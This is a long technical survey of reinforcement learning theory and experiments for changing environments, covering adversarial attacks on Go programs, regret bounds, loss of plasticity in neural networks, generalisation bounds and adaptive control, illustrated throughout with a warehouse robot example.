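In experiments with the board game Go, adversaries almost always beat a strong agent that had stopped learning. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attacks on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The researchers trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. These opponents won over 99% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and over 97% when it searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level.

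The opponents had found a particular kind of position that KataGo misjudged, but they were weak at Go in general and lost even to amateurs. Other superhuman programs had the same weakness, and human experts learned to exploit it. Versions of KataGo trained against the attack were still vulnerable.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences: training the program on hand-made positions, training it in repeated rounds against new attackers, and changing the architecture of its network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the old one.

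These results are strong evidence that a fixed policy can perform very well against ordinary opponents and still fail almost every time against one that has studied it. Go favours the defender, since the rules never change and the programs' average play is far above human level. A policy close to the minimax value would not lose nearly every game to a weak player, so superhuman strength does not imply even an approximate minimax guarantee.

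The experiments provide much less evidence about agents that adapt. The adversaries trained against frozen copies of the program, which could not learn from their defeats during the attack. Repeated adversarial training is closer to adaptation, but each new adversary still faced a frozen version. The experiments did not test whether a program that updated itself after every loss would recover, or how many games it would need. The regret bounds for Markov games do not settle this either, because they grow with the number of states, and Go has about $10^{170}$ legal positions. Continual learning would also let the adversary lose some games on purpose to teach the program bad habits.

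## Do the guarantees extend to very large problems and neural networks?

The regret bounds for finite MDPs grow with the number of states, and most systems that people want to deploy have too many states to list. Go has an extremely large number of states, and a robot with a camera has even more, since every possible image is a different state. Theorists handle large problems by assuming that the states share a simple structure. Engineers mostly use neural networks, which nobody has shown to meet this assumption and which can gradually lose their ability to learn.

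### What replaces the number of states?

The warehouse robot has 100 states, and adding another quantity with ten levels, such as the weight of the load or the slope of the floor, multiplies that number by ten. The bound for restarted Q-learning becomes informative only after a run whose length is proportional to the number of states $S$, so adding six such quantities increases the required run from 220,000 years to 220 billion. For SWUCRL2-CW, the algorithm by Cheung and colleagues for continuous runs, the length grows as $S^{8/3}$, so each new quantity multiplies it by about 460. Better algorithms cannot remove this growth entirely, because the lower bounds also grow with $S$. In the worst case, the agent learns nothing about one state from data on the others and has to relearn each one separately.

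In a linear MDP, the bounds depend on the number of features $d$ instead of the numbers of states and actions, but they grow quickly with $d$. Under the better of the two bounds that Zhou and colleagues prove for restarts, doubling $d$ makes the shortest informative run 16 times as long. Their lower bound is of order $d^{2/3}H^{1/3}\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, so doubling $d$ would still make the run four times as long for an algorithm that matched it.

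The guarantees require the known features of a linear MDP, or the more general function class in the theorem by Feng and colleagues, to fit the environment before and after every change. A small variation budget does not ensure this, since even a slight change can produce dynamics that the features or function class cannot express.

Suppose the robot predicts its stopping distance as $cv^2$, where $v$ is its speed, and estimates $c$ from experience. On the dry floor, $c=0.25$ is exactly right, because the robot needs 0.25 metres to stop from 1 metre per second and 1 metre to stop from its full speed of 2 metres per second. On the wet floor, the tyres still grip at the lower speed, so that stopping distance is unchanged, but from full speed the robot needs 2 metres. No value of $c$ fits both distances. If the robot makes 100 slow stops for every fast one, a least-squares fit gives $c\approx0.28$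 and predicts 1.14 metres from full speed. More data in the same proportions will not correct this error. The robot can go on losing reward for the rest of the run, so its regret can grow linearly after a single change.

### How long does it take to update a plan?

Regret bounds count lost reward and ignore computing time. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, ask how much computation an agent needs to keep its plan current if it knows exactly what has changed. Each update is as small as possible: for one action in one state, some probability moves from one next state to another. The algorithm must track the optimal value from the start state, but only roughly. It has to tell whether this value ever reaches $H/4$ or always stays below $H/100$. Over a long sequence of updates, the average time per update is, in the worst case, at least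 of order

$$(SAH)^{1-o(1)},$$

if the strong exponential time hypothesis holds. The term $o(1)$ tends to zero as the problem grows, so the time is almost proportional to the number of combinations of state, action and step. If every action has only a few possible next states, planning from scratch takes about equally long, so the agent can hardly do better than start over.

For the robot with 100 states, $SAH$ is 180,000, which a computer handles in well under a second. If the state consists of ten quantities with ten levels each, there are $10^{10}$ states and $SAH$ is $1.8\times10^{13}$. At a billion operations per second, with constants set to one, each update takes about five hours.

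The hypothesis concerns $k$-SAT, a puzzle with $n$ true-or-false variables and a list of clauses. Each clause contains up to $k$ conditions, at least one of which must hold. The task is to determine whether some assignment of the variables satisfies every clause. Trying every assignment takes about $2^n$ steps. Faster algorithms exist for small $k$, but under the hypothesis their advantage disappears as $k$ grows, in the sense that for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is some $k$ for which no algorithm runs in time $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$. This conjecture is stronger than P ≠ NP, and neither has been proved.

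The proof uses an intermediate problem that can be pictured as $n$ boxes of items and $n$ shorter lists of items. Either some box contains everything on some list, or no box contains more than a tiny share of any list. Comparing every box with every list takes about $n^2$ comparisons. Abboud, Rubinstein and Williams proved in 2017 that, if the hypothesis is true, no algorithm can distinguish the two cases substantially faster.

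Papadimitriou and Peng turn this into an MDP. The agent chooses a box, draws a random item from it, and earns a reward if the item is on the current list. The transitions from the items encode the list, so a few updates replace it with the next one. An algorithm that tracks the optimal value therefore reveals, for each list, whether any box contains all of it. Going through all the lists must take about $n^2$ steps. There are only slightly more than $n$ updates, so each update takes about $n$ steps on average. The MDP has about as many states as there are boxes.

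One draw does not clearly separate the two cases. If a box holds eight items and the list has two, the agent draws a listed item with probability 1/4 even from a matching box. The full construction therefore lets the agent try again. With a match, at least one of four attempts succeeds with a probability of about 68%, while without a match the probability stays close to zero. Spreading the boxes over different actions and steps then raises the bound from about $S$ to about $SAH$.

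An added action is much easier to handle. Papadimitriou and Peng give an algorithm that keeps the optimal value accurate to within $\varepsilon$ in an average time of order $H^5/\varepsilon^3$ per added action, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of states. A new action can only raise the optimal values. The algorithm passes an increase on to earlier states only if it exceeds $\varepsilon/4H$, and because no value can exceed $H$, this happens at most $4H^2/\varepsilon$ times per state. After a leak, values can fall and then rise again when the floor dries, so the number of updates has no such limit.

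If the robot tolerates an error of a tenth of the largest possible value, $H^5/\varepsilon^3$ is about 360 million operations. Planning from scratch takes fewer operations than this with 100 states, but about 50,000 times as many with $10^{10}$ states. In a very large warehouse, the robot could therefore account for a newly opened door in less than a second, while a leak might require hours of computation.

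Updating after a change might also require very little computation. In the hard example, any replacement of the list can change which box is best, and the boxes follow no pattern an algorithm could use. A leak in one aisle, by contrast, affects only routes through that aisle, so an algorithm could leave all other values alone. Papadimitriou and Peng treat their theorem as a warning sign and say that a worst-case result never settles how difficult a problem is in deep learning. They conjecture that a similar bound holds with function approximation, but they don't prove it.

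### Training while the environment changes

The environment keeps changing while an agent computes. *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Ding and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier work measured change per episode, as if the environment paused during training, and instead models change in real time. In ten seconds, for example, an agent can observe the environment ten times and make one training update after each observation, or observe it four times and make three updates between observations. Observing more often gives the agent a more accurate picture of the environment but leaves time for fewer updates per observation, so its policy is less well optimized for that picture.

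In their analysis, the loss from an imperfect policy shrinks exponentially with training time, while the loss from an outdated model grows. Suppose the first loss starts at 1 and falls by 10% each second, while the second starts at 0 and grows by 0.01 each second. After $x$ seconds, the total loss is $0.9^x+0.01x$, which is smallest at about 22 seconds. If the environment changes twice as fast, so that the second loss grows by 0.02 each second, the best training time falls to about 16 seconds.

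Lee and colleagues prove sublinear dynamic regret for finite MDPs if the total change grows slowly enough. Their agent explores by counting how often it has tried each action in each state. For larger problems, they replace the counts with an ensemble of neural networks, but they support this version only with experiments. They tested it on three simulated robots with seven patterns of change. It had the highest average return of five methods in 14 of the 21 combinations. All the changes affected the rewards, so the experiments provide little evidence about changes in dynamics, such as a leak.

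### Networks that stop learning

An agent that restarts after each change has to learn as well the hundredth time as the first. A neural network that keeps its old weights may fail to do this because of loss of plasticity, a decline in its ability to learn new things after long training. This differs from forgetting, because a network can keep its old skills and still fail to acquire new ones. Agents that adapt in context avoid loss of plasticity after deployment, since their weights no longer change.

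Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, demonstrated the effect in a large set of experiments. In one experiment, networks learned to distinguish two kinds of object in photographs, such as cats and houses, and then moved on to another pair. They trained on 1,200 images per task and went through them 250 times. The tasks stayed equally difficult on average. On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of new images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

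In another of their experiments, which resembles the leak, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk while the friction between its feet and the floor changed every 2 million steps. It used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for training deep agents. The robot did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. When friction stayed constant, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second, 20 million steps take 23 days. The regret bounds become informative only over far longer runs, and a deep agent could stop learning long before then.

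The collapse is avoidable. Dohare and colleagues developed continual backpropagation, which occasionally replaces a little-used unit of the network with a new random one. The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so adding it does not change the network's output at first. In one image experiment, the algorithm replaced about one unit in the last layer every 200 updates. When combined with a small penalty on large weights, it let the walking robot keep learning with little or no loss of plasticity. This is strong evidence that neural networks need not lose plasticity, but it does not establish how well a network will learn after the next change.

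Recent theory explains some of the ways networks get stuck. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent cannot escape two kinds of trap. In one, a unit stops responding to its inputs, so its incoming weights receive no gradient. In the other, several units become copies of each other and receive identical updates, so a network of 1,000 units in 500 identical pairs keeps behaving like a network of 500. In the paper's experiments with simple networks, a single step with noise of 1% of the gradient's size was enough to start an escape. Vision transformers also escaped but did not move far from the trap. How stable these traps are in general is an open theoretical question.

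*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) identifies another cause in agents that store and reuse all their experience. After $k$ episodes, the newest makes up only $1/k$ of the data, so if the network already fits the old data, the new episode contributes a gradient of order $1/k$. After 10,000 dry trips, the robot's first wet trip has a weight of about one in 10,000. The paper's remedy is to sample recent data more often, which resembles the discounting in the regret bounds. This improved several algorithms on standard benchmarks. The proof covers a simplified algorithm, and the $1/k$ result applies only to the last step of an episode. At earlier steps, the values the network is trained to predict also change, which can produce larger gradients.

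It is also difficult to detect early that a network is losing its ability to learn. Researchers often measure the rank of a network's internal features, which is roughly the number of independent ways it can tell inputs apart. In *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) construct a network that has an effective rank of 98 on 100 possible inputs but makes no progress on a certain task at any learning rate. A sufficiently wide network with random weights removes nearly all of the error on the same task in one step. They propose a measure based on the strength and reliability of the gradient, but it guarantees only a minimum improvement in the next training step. They also study only supervised learning, where no agent's actions affect the data.

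In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) found that networks lost much less plasticity when one task blended gradually into the next than when tasks switched abruptly. If this carries over to reinforcement learning, gradual tyre wear would be less of a problem for the robot than a sudden leak. Their theorem assumes that the network starts near a minimum with a bowl-shaped error surface around it and that each small change barely moves the bowl. Deep networks don't necessarily meet these conditions.

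A cruder remedy is to reset the networks to fresh random weights. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on simulated robots trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), another common deep learning algorithm, with noise added to their sensors and actions. Resetting every 200,000 steps helped on the two harder of three tasks, and it helped more as sensor noise increased. Under sensor noise, resets alone worked better than resets combined with layer normalisation, which keeps signals inside the network at a similar scale. In the hardest settings, agents failed mainly because their value estimates diverged, rather than because they gradually lost plasticity. These comparisons are somewhat uncertain because each setting had only five runs.

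### Where the regret proofs fail

None of this work proves a regret bound for deep agents. Three steps in the usual proofs do not carry over to neural networks, although this does not show that deep agents must have high regret.

The proofs require a confidence set that contains the true environment or its optimal values. In a small MDP, the agent can construct one by counting how often it has tried each action in each state. A robot with a camera almost never sees the same image twice, so it can't construct the set this way, and its error on a new image depends on how its neural network generalises. Engineers often train several networks and use their disagreement to measure uncertainty. But if all the networks were trained on dry floors, they may predict the same wrong stopping distance after the leak wets the floor.

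The agent also has to explore enough to correct its errors. Optimistic algorithms use their confidence sets to do this. PPO and SAC explore mainly by adding randomness to their actions, which, like DARLING's random probing, seldom reaches states that require a long sequence of specific actions. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found that the amount of randomness in PPO significantly influences the loss of plasticity, the decline in the network's ability to learn, so adjusting exploration may also affect training.

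Finally, many proofs assume that the agent finds the function in its class that best fits the data. With linear models, this is an ordinary least-squares problem. The training error of a neural network, however, has many separate minima. *Broximal Alignment for Global Non-Convex Optimization* (2026) notes that for such functions, existing theory ensures at best that training approaches a point with no obvious local improvement, which may be far from the best solution. Stronger results exist for very wide networks that start from suitable random weights, but Wu and colleagues point out that these may not apply to a reinforcement learning agent, because it starts each round of training from the weights that the previous round produced. A reset restores the random start, but the network then has to relearn from stored data. If most of those data come from before the leak, it will mostly relearn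 the dry floor.

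## What can be promised for an agent trained in advance on many environments?

A network whose weights stay fixed after deployment cannot lose plasticity, but its training has to prepare it for changes such as a leak. Designers therefore train such agents on many environments, usually simulated ones, and hope this prepares them for the one they will meet. The main guarantee for such agents is a generalisation bound.

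### Training on dry and wet floors

In domain randomisation, the simulator draws new conditions, such as the floor's grip, the weight of the load or the lighting, for each training episode. Meta-reinforcement learning uses similar training, but aims for an agent that can work out its conditions from a little experience and adjust to them. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) models domain randomisation as a latent MDP, in which each episode uses one MDP drawn at random from a set and the agent is not told which. It stresses that the agent's policy needs memory.

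The warehouse robot shows why. Suppose half of the training warehouses are dry and half are wet, and an episode is ten deliveries. As before, driving fast earns 1.0 per delivery on a dry floor and 0.2 on a wet one, and driving slowly earns 0.6 on either. A robot without memory averages 6.0 per episode whether it drives fast or slowly. A robot with memory can make its first delivery fast, measure how long it takes to stop, and slow down if the floor is wet. It earns 10 in a dry warehouse and 5.6 in a wet one, for an average of 7.8. A robot told the floor condition in advance would average 8.0, because it would avoid the one fast delivery that the robot with memory makes in every wet warehouse.

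*On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this limit. When different environments have opposite best actions, an agent that cannot learn after deployment cannot perform close to the best in each of them. In some cases its average shortfall is at least half of the largest possible reward. Guarantees for agents that stop learning therefore use a weaker benchmark, the policy with the highest average reward across environments.

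### A bound on the average cost

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, adapted a bound from the theory of classification by treating each environment as one data point. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". The cost of a run lies between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the robot collides with something and 0 if it does not. The designer draws $N$ training environments independently from a distribution $\mathcal D$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over this draw,

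$$C_{\mathcal D}(P)\ \le\ C_S(P)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

The trained agent $P$ is a probability distribution over policies, from which the robot draws one to follow. $C_S(P)$ is its average cost on the training environments, and $C_{\mathcal D}(P)$ is its expected cost on a new environment from the same distribution. $P_0$ is a distribution over policies that the designer fixes before seeing any training environment. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between $P$ and $P_0$ measures, in nats, how far training has moved the agent from $P_0$. If $P_0$ is uniform over $5\times10^{21}$ policies and training selects one of them, the divergence is about 50 nats.

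For $N=1{,}000$, a divergence of 50 nats and 95% confidence, the logarithm is about 7.1. The gap between training and new environments is then at most the square root of $57.1/2{,}000$, or about 0.17. A robot that collides in 5% of its training environments therefore has a guaranteed collision rate of at most 22% in new ones. The same bound applies to returns between 0 and 1. It would be 0.53 with 100 training environments and 0.05 with 10,000.

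$N$ is the number of environments, so a thousand trips through one warehouse add only one to $N$. The guarantee is also an average across environments, so a robot that always collides in 22% of warehouses and never in the rest could meet a guaranteed collision rate of 22%.

The bound can cover an agent that adapts, as long as its weights stay fixed, because Majumdar and colleagues allow policies to use the history of sensor readings. It can also cover change during a run, because the environment includes every outside influence. For example, one data point can be a month in a warehouse where a pipe leaks on day 12. The designer then needs 1,000 simulated months in which leaks are as frequent and as bad as they will be in deployment.

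In experiments the bounds were fairly tight. A simulated vehicle had to steer among 20 to 40 cylinders using one of 50 simple policies. After 1,000 training environments, the theorem guaranteed a collision rate of at most 12.1% with 99% confidence, and the rate in 100,000 new environments was about 8.8%. The gap is small because choosing among only 50 policies adds at most 3.9 nats to the bound's complexity term. For a neural network that controls a robot arm, 2,000 training objects were enough to guarantee that it would pick up at least 70.6% of new objects on average. Such guarantees are therefore possible for neural networks, although this one grasped objects with a fixed manoeuvre and did not make a long sequence of decisions.

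### When deployment differs from training

A distribution shift is a difference between the distributions of environments in training and deployment. Conditions that the training distribution did not cover are out of distribution. The total variation distance measures the size of a shift as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If 10% of warehouses in training and 30% in deployment are wet, and nothing else differs, the distance is 0.2.

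When costs lie between 0 and 1, a shift of this size can raise the expected cost by up to 0.2. In the example, the gap grows from 0.17 to 0.37, and the guaranteed upper limit on the collision rate rises from 22% to 42%. More training environments reduce the 0.17 but not the 0.2. The 0.2 is the worst case. A robot that always collides on wet floors and never on dry ones would reach it, because its collision rate would rise from 10% to 30%, but the rate would not rise for a robot that brakes well on both.

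Majumdar and colleagues tested a shift of about this size by increasing the cylinders' average radius by 0.11 metres. The shift had a KL divergence of 0.0819, which by a standard inequality means a total variation distance of at most about 0.2. Their bound for shifted environments holds for every deployment distribution within this divergence.

| Training environments | Guaranteed collision rate without shift | Guaranteed collision rate with shift | Estimated collision rate with shift |
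|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10.7% | 27.6% | 8.1% |
| 1,000 | 8.9% | 23.8% | 8.0% |
| 5,000 | 7.0% | 19.7% | 8.2% |
| 10,000 | 6.6% | 18.5% | 8.0% |

The vehicle performed well with the larger cylinders, but the guarantee had to allow for shifts that would have hurt it more. The researchers also knew the size of the shift because they had chosen it. A warehouse operator has to assume a limit on the shift's size or estimate one from deployment data, and if that limit is too low, the guarantee does not apply.

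### What earlier training can save

An agent that keeps learning after deployment can use its earlier training to learn faster. Ye and colleagues study this with the Policy Collection-Elimination algorithm. During training, it compiles a short list of policies, each with a predicted reward, so that nearly every training environment has a near-optimal policy on the list. In deployment, the agent follows the policy with the highest predicted reward and removes it from the list if its average reward differs too much from the prediction.

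Over $K$ episodes, the regret is of order $\sqrt{CK}$, ignoring logarithms, where $C$ is the smallest number of environments that together make up all but $1/\sqrt K$ of the probability. Without earlier training, the usual bound is of order $\sqrt{SAHK}$, and $SAH$ is 180,000 for the robot. If ten kinds of floor are enough, and constants and logarithms are set to one, the bound becomes informative after 10 trips instead of 180,000. But the training needs on the order of $CK$ environments, or 10,000 for a run of 1,000 trips, and the agent has to find a near-optimal policy for each.

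In very long runs, the advantage of training in advance shrinks to at most a constant factor. Ye and colleagues construct a set of environments in which even an agent that knows their exact distribution eventually has at least one sixteenth of the regret of an agent that knows nothing about it. Training provides a fixed amount of information, but the agent needs more precise knowledge of its environment the longer it plays.

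All of this assumes that the environment stays the same after deployment. Suppose the list contains fast driving with a predicted reward of 1.0 and slow driving with 0.6, and the floor gets wet after 700 of 1,000 deliveries. The algorithm averages all rewards since it adopted its current policy, so after 300 wet deliveries the average is still 0.76. That is 0.24 below the prediction, but the algorithm's rule requires a difference of about 0.28, so the robot never slows down. If the floor got wet early enough for the robot to notice, it would permanently remove fast driving from its list, even if the floor later dried. An agent trained in advance can therefore identify a new environment quickly and still fail to adapt when that environment changes.

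### Similar environments can still be hard

*When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (Malik, Li and Ravikumar, 2021) shows that whether training on similar environments works depends on how similarity is defined. Suppose that episodes last $H$ steps, and that two environments differ by at most $\xi_r$ in their rewards and by a total variation distance of at most $\xi_p$ in their transition probabilities for any state and action. The value of any policy then differs between them by at most $H(\xi_r+\xi_p)$, so a policy performs almost equally well in both if the differences are far below $1/H$. With episodes of 600 steps and total rewards between 0 and 1, $\xi_r+\xi_p=0.0001$ changes a policy's value by at most 0.06. The leak, however, changes the transition probabilities for one braking action by 0.9, which raises the bound to at least 540 and makes it uninformative, since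 values can't differ by more than 1.

Once the differences reach the order of $1/H$, the problem can become exponentially hard. This holds even if one policy is optimal from the starting state in every environment, and even if the agent can solve each environment quickly and try any action in any state. With $d$ features and $A$ actions, finding a policy that is within $1/4$ of the best linear policy on average can take on the order of $\min\{A^H,2^d\}$ trials. For 20 steps, three actions and enough features, that is about 3.5 billion. The optimal policies that are easy to find in each environment give the agent no information about the one that works everywhere. By the same bound, a meta-learner may need exponentially many training trials to solve new environments substantially faster than an agent that starts from scratch.

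Malik and colleagues also give a condition that avoids the problem. One policy must be near-optimal from every state in every environment, and all the environments must share the same deterministic dynamics. For 20-step episodes with three actions, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula requires about 310,000 sampled environments for each step of the episode. The theorem does not help with the leak, which changes both the dynamics and the best policy. The researchers call their setting a toy one and expect the exact boundary between easy and hard cases to lie between the two conditions they studied.

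### Why too few environments hide information

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that limited training turns a fully observed task into one with hidden information. Several environments are consistent with what the agent saw in training, and it does not know which of them it is in. They call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP (partially observable MDP) is an MDP in which the agent cannot see the whole state. For example, every image from a robot's camera may contain all the information the robot needs, but the robot may still not know what an unfamiliar image means.

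One example is a robot that feeds otters at a zoo. It can find the otters by looking through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or by reading a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so standard training favours the map. In new zoos it may misread the map, and if it does so more than 5% of the time, looking through the windows is better. A strategy can therefore be the best choice for new environments even if another strategy did better in every training environment.

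The way an agent responds to its own mistakes also matters. In another example, the agent guesses what an image shows, losing one point for each wrong guess, and tries again until it is right. The best policy for the training images always gives the same answer to the same image. If an agent with this policy misreads 10% of new images and has up to 20 attempts at each, it repeats each mistake 20 times and loses an average of 2 points per image. An agent that misread just as many images but ruled out each wrong answer after trying it would lose at most 0.9 points on average, because there are only nine wrong answers. A robot that judges from the camera image alone that the floor is dry repeats its mistake in the same way if it keeps driving fast after several long stops suggest otherwise.

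Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal for one of the possible environments can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy under uncertainty. Adding randomness to an agent's actions does not fix this in general, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent is in each situation. The best policy usually needs memory, for the same reason as in the example of the wet and dry floors.

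They also developed an algorithm, LEEP, that trains several policies on different samples of the training environments and penalises them for disagreeing. They tested it on Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. After training on 200 levels, LEEP did better on new levels than PPO in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training levels of a maze game, PPO got worse on new levels as it trained and ended below the untrained policy. LEEP avoided this decline. The results fit the theory, but each comparison in the four games rests on only five training runs, and the levels did not change during play.

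### Adapting with fixed weights

In-context adaptation is now a common way to give an agent memory. The agent is usually a transformer that takes its recent states, actions and rewards as input and outputs the next action. *One for All* (2026) says there is still little principled understanding of how and why such transformers generalise across tasks. It cites earlier work showing that the layers of a simplified linear transformer can carry out steps of gradient descent on value estimates while the network processes its input.

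*Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* goes further and claims a regret bound for changing environments. The transformer is trained on $N$ independent recorded runs of $T$ rounds each to predict the actions that a reference algorithm would have chosen. The paper constructs a transformer that imitates MASTER, the algorithm that restarts when its tests detect a change. This transformer copies the record once for each length in MASTER's schedule and masks parts of the copies at random to reproduce MASTER's random starts. It then keeps the shortest active copy, and clears the memory when a test detects a change.

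With $A$ actions, the claimed bound is of order

$$T^2\sqrt{R}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(\mathcal N T/\delta)}{N}}+\sqrt\varepsilon\right)+\varepsilon AT+\min\{\sqrt{LT},\ \Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}+\sqrt T\},$$

apart from logarithms. The first term is mainly the error from learning from a limited number of runs. In it, $\mathcal N$ measures how many meaningfully different networks the training could produce, and $R$ measures how differently the trained transformer and the reference algorithm act over a whole run. The second term is the error from imperfect imitation, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the logarithm of any action's probability. The last term is MASTER's own regret, and the paper takes it directly from Wei and Luo. If their disputed proof fails, the two error terms could still show that the transformer does about as well as MASTER, but not how well that is.

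The theorem assumes that a transformer can represent the reference algorithm to any accuracy, which earlier work has shown for some standard algorithms. It assumes nothing about how much the training environments change. This is surprising, because training only on constant environments does not teach a network when to restart. The factor $R$ should reflect such a mismatch. However, the proof bounds $R$ using a result that shows a suitable network exists, and applies that result to the network that training produced. This step seems to need a further argument.

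To make both error terms small, the theorem requires at least $T^3\ln T$ recorded runs, up to a constant, and an $\varepsilon$ of at most $T^{-3}$. With constants set to one, runs of 1,000 rounds need about 7 billion recordings, and the formula for the network's width gives about $10^{13}$ units per layer. The paper says that large language models readily meet its requirements on data and size, but this width is far beyond any current network. Runs of 1.24 billion rounds, the shortest in which MASTER's tests can fire, would need about $4\times10^{28}$ recordings.

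The theorem also measures change only in the rewards. In the step-by-step model of the robot, the leak changes only the dynamics, so the measured change is zero.

### Outside the training range

The same paper tested a transformer with 16 layers on bandit problems in which the rewards rose and fell in a regular cycle. The training cycles lasted 200, 100, 67 and 50 rounds. On a new cycle of 56 rounds, within this range, the transformer did better than standard bandit algorithms, whether or not they were combined with MASTER. It lost this advantage on a cycle of 40 rounds, which is 25% faster than the fastest training cycle. According to the paper, this was probably because the training data included too few fast changes. The training set had 400,000 samples, about a hundredth of the 42 million runs that the theorem's formula gives for 200 rounds.

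Larger and more varied training sets may extend the range of environments an agent can handle. *Vintix II* (2026) describes an earlier transformer, trained in 2025 on tasks from many domains, that adapted well on its training tasks but had limited success on new ones. *Vintix II* uses a different training method and reports substantially better results on unseen tasks. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025) trains a policy to infer conditions such as friction and wind from its recent states and actions. It also uses a single policy to race 100 vehicles that the policy had not trained on. These tests measure performance on the chosen tasks and vehicles but don't bound it on others. The racing test also doesn't cover changes during a race, because each vehicle's handling stays the same throughout.

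*Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) calculates what nearby conditions would look like. If the designer knows how the dynamics and rewards depend on a quantity such as grip, the method replaces this dependence with a straight line through the training condition and uses it to generate more training data. Its theory concerns small changes in smooth environments. For example, suppose the robot's stopping distance is inversely proportional to grip and is 1 metre on the dry floor. If the grip falls by 10%, the line gives 1.10 metres and the true distance is 1.11. If a leak halves the grip, the line gives 1.5 metres, but the true distance is 2.

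## What do adaptive control and robust planning guarantee?

Generalisation bounds depend on training environments that resemble deployment. Control engineers can often rely instead on a formula for the dynamics with only a few unknown numbers. In adaptive control, the controller adjusts its settings while it runs to compensate for these unknown numbers, and a proof shows that the whole system stays stable. Robust planning does not adapt, but prepares for the worst case in a set of possible dynamics. Neither guarantee needs millions of rounds to become informative, but both fail if the formula or the set does not include the actual dynamics.

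Aircraft autopilots motivated much of the early work on adaptive control (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021, *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*). A fast aircraft meets such varied conditions that fixed controller settings would limit it to a small range of them. The MIT rule of 1958 adjusted each setting in whichever direction reduced the current error. This could make the system unstable, especially if the adjustments lagged behind the measurements, so researchers began to design the adjustment rule and the stability proof together.

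### A complete stability proof

Suppose the warehouse robot has to follow the centre line of an aisle. Let $x$ be its sideways distance from the line in metres and $u$ its steering correction in metres per second. Without steering, the distance grows or shrinks at a rate $a$ that depends on the load and the floor:

$$\dot x = ax+u .$$

The engineer knows this formula but not $a$. The controller steers back in proportion to the distance, $u=-kx$. This gives $\dot x=(a-k)x$, so the robot returns to the line if the gain $k$ is larger than $a$. While the robot is off the line, the controller raises the gain according to $\dot k=\gamma x^2$, where $\gamma$ sets the speed of adaptation.

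The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that plays the role of energy:

$$V=\frac{x^2}{2}+\frac{(k-a-1)^2}{2\gamma}.$$

Nobody can calculate $V$ while the robot is driving, because it contains the unknown $a$. The proof needs only its rate of change:

$$\dot V=x\dot x+\frac{(k-a-1)\,\dot k}{\gamma}=(a-k)x^2+(k-a-1)x^2=-x^2 .$$

The unknown number $a$ cancels out, so $V$ never increases. Both terms of $V$ are squares, so neither can exceed the initial value $V(0)$, and the robot's distance from the line is at most $\sqrt{2V(0)}$. The total of $x^2$ over time also stays below $V(0)$, and since $x$ cannot change arbitrarily fast, it must tend to zero.

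For example, let $a=1$ and $\gamma=100$, and let the robot start 10 centimetres off the line with a gain of zero. The proof guarantees that it stays within 22 centimetres of the line. It drifts out to 14 centimetres and then returns to the line, while the gain settles at 2.41. With $\gamma=1$, it drifts out to a metre before the gain is large enough to bring it back. The theorem holds in both cases, even though the second robot may hit the shelves. The limit also depends on $a$, so the engineer must know how large $a$ can be to work out how wide to make the aisle. Barrier functions, which keep a system inside a permitted region, address this problem more directly.

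Annaswamy and Fradkov give the general version for systems with several states. Their version assumes that the controller can measure every state, that some fixed setting would produce the desired behaviour (the matching condition), and that the engineer knows which way the control acts. If the steering motor is wired backwards, the same rule gives $\dot x=(a+k)x$, and every increase in the gain drives the robot away from the line faster. When some states are hidden, the standard designs require the engineer to know more about the system, such as the number of states. *Adaptive backstepping*, a method from the 1990s, extends the approach to many nonlinear systems with unknown constants of any size, according to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026).

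### When the unknown number changes

The proof treats $a$ as constant. If $a$ changes while the robot drives, the second term of $V$ changes with it, and

$$\dot V=-x^2-\frac{(k-a-1)\,\dot a}{\gamma}.$$

The added term is positive when the gain is below $a+1$ and $a$ is rising, or above $a+1$ and $a$ is falling. If $\gamma=100$, the gain is one unit below $a+1$, and $a$ is rising by 1 per second, the term equals 0.01. That is larger than $x^2$ whenever the robot is within 10 centimetres of the line, so $V$ can grow and the proof no longer works.

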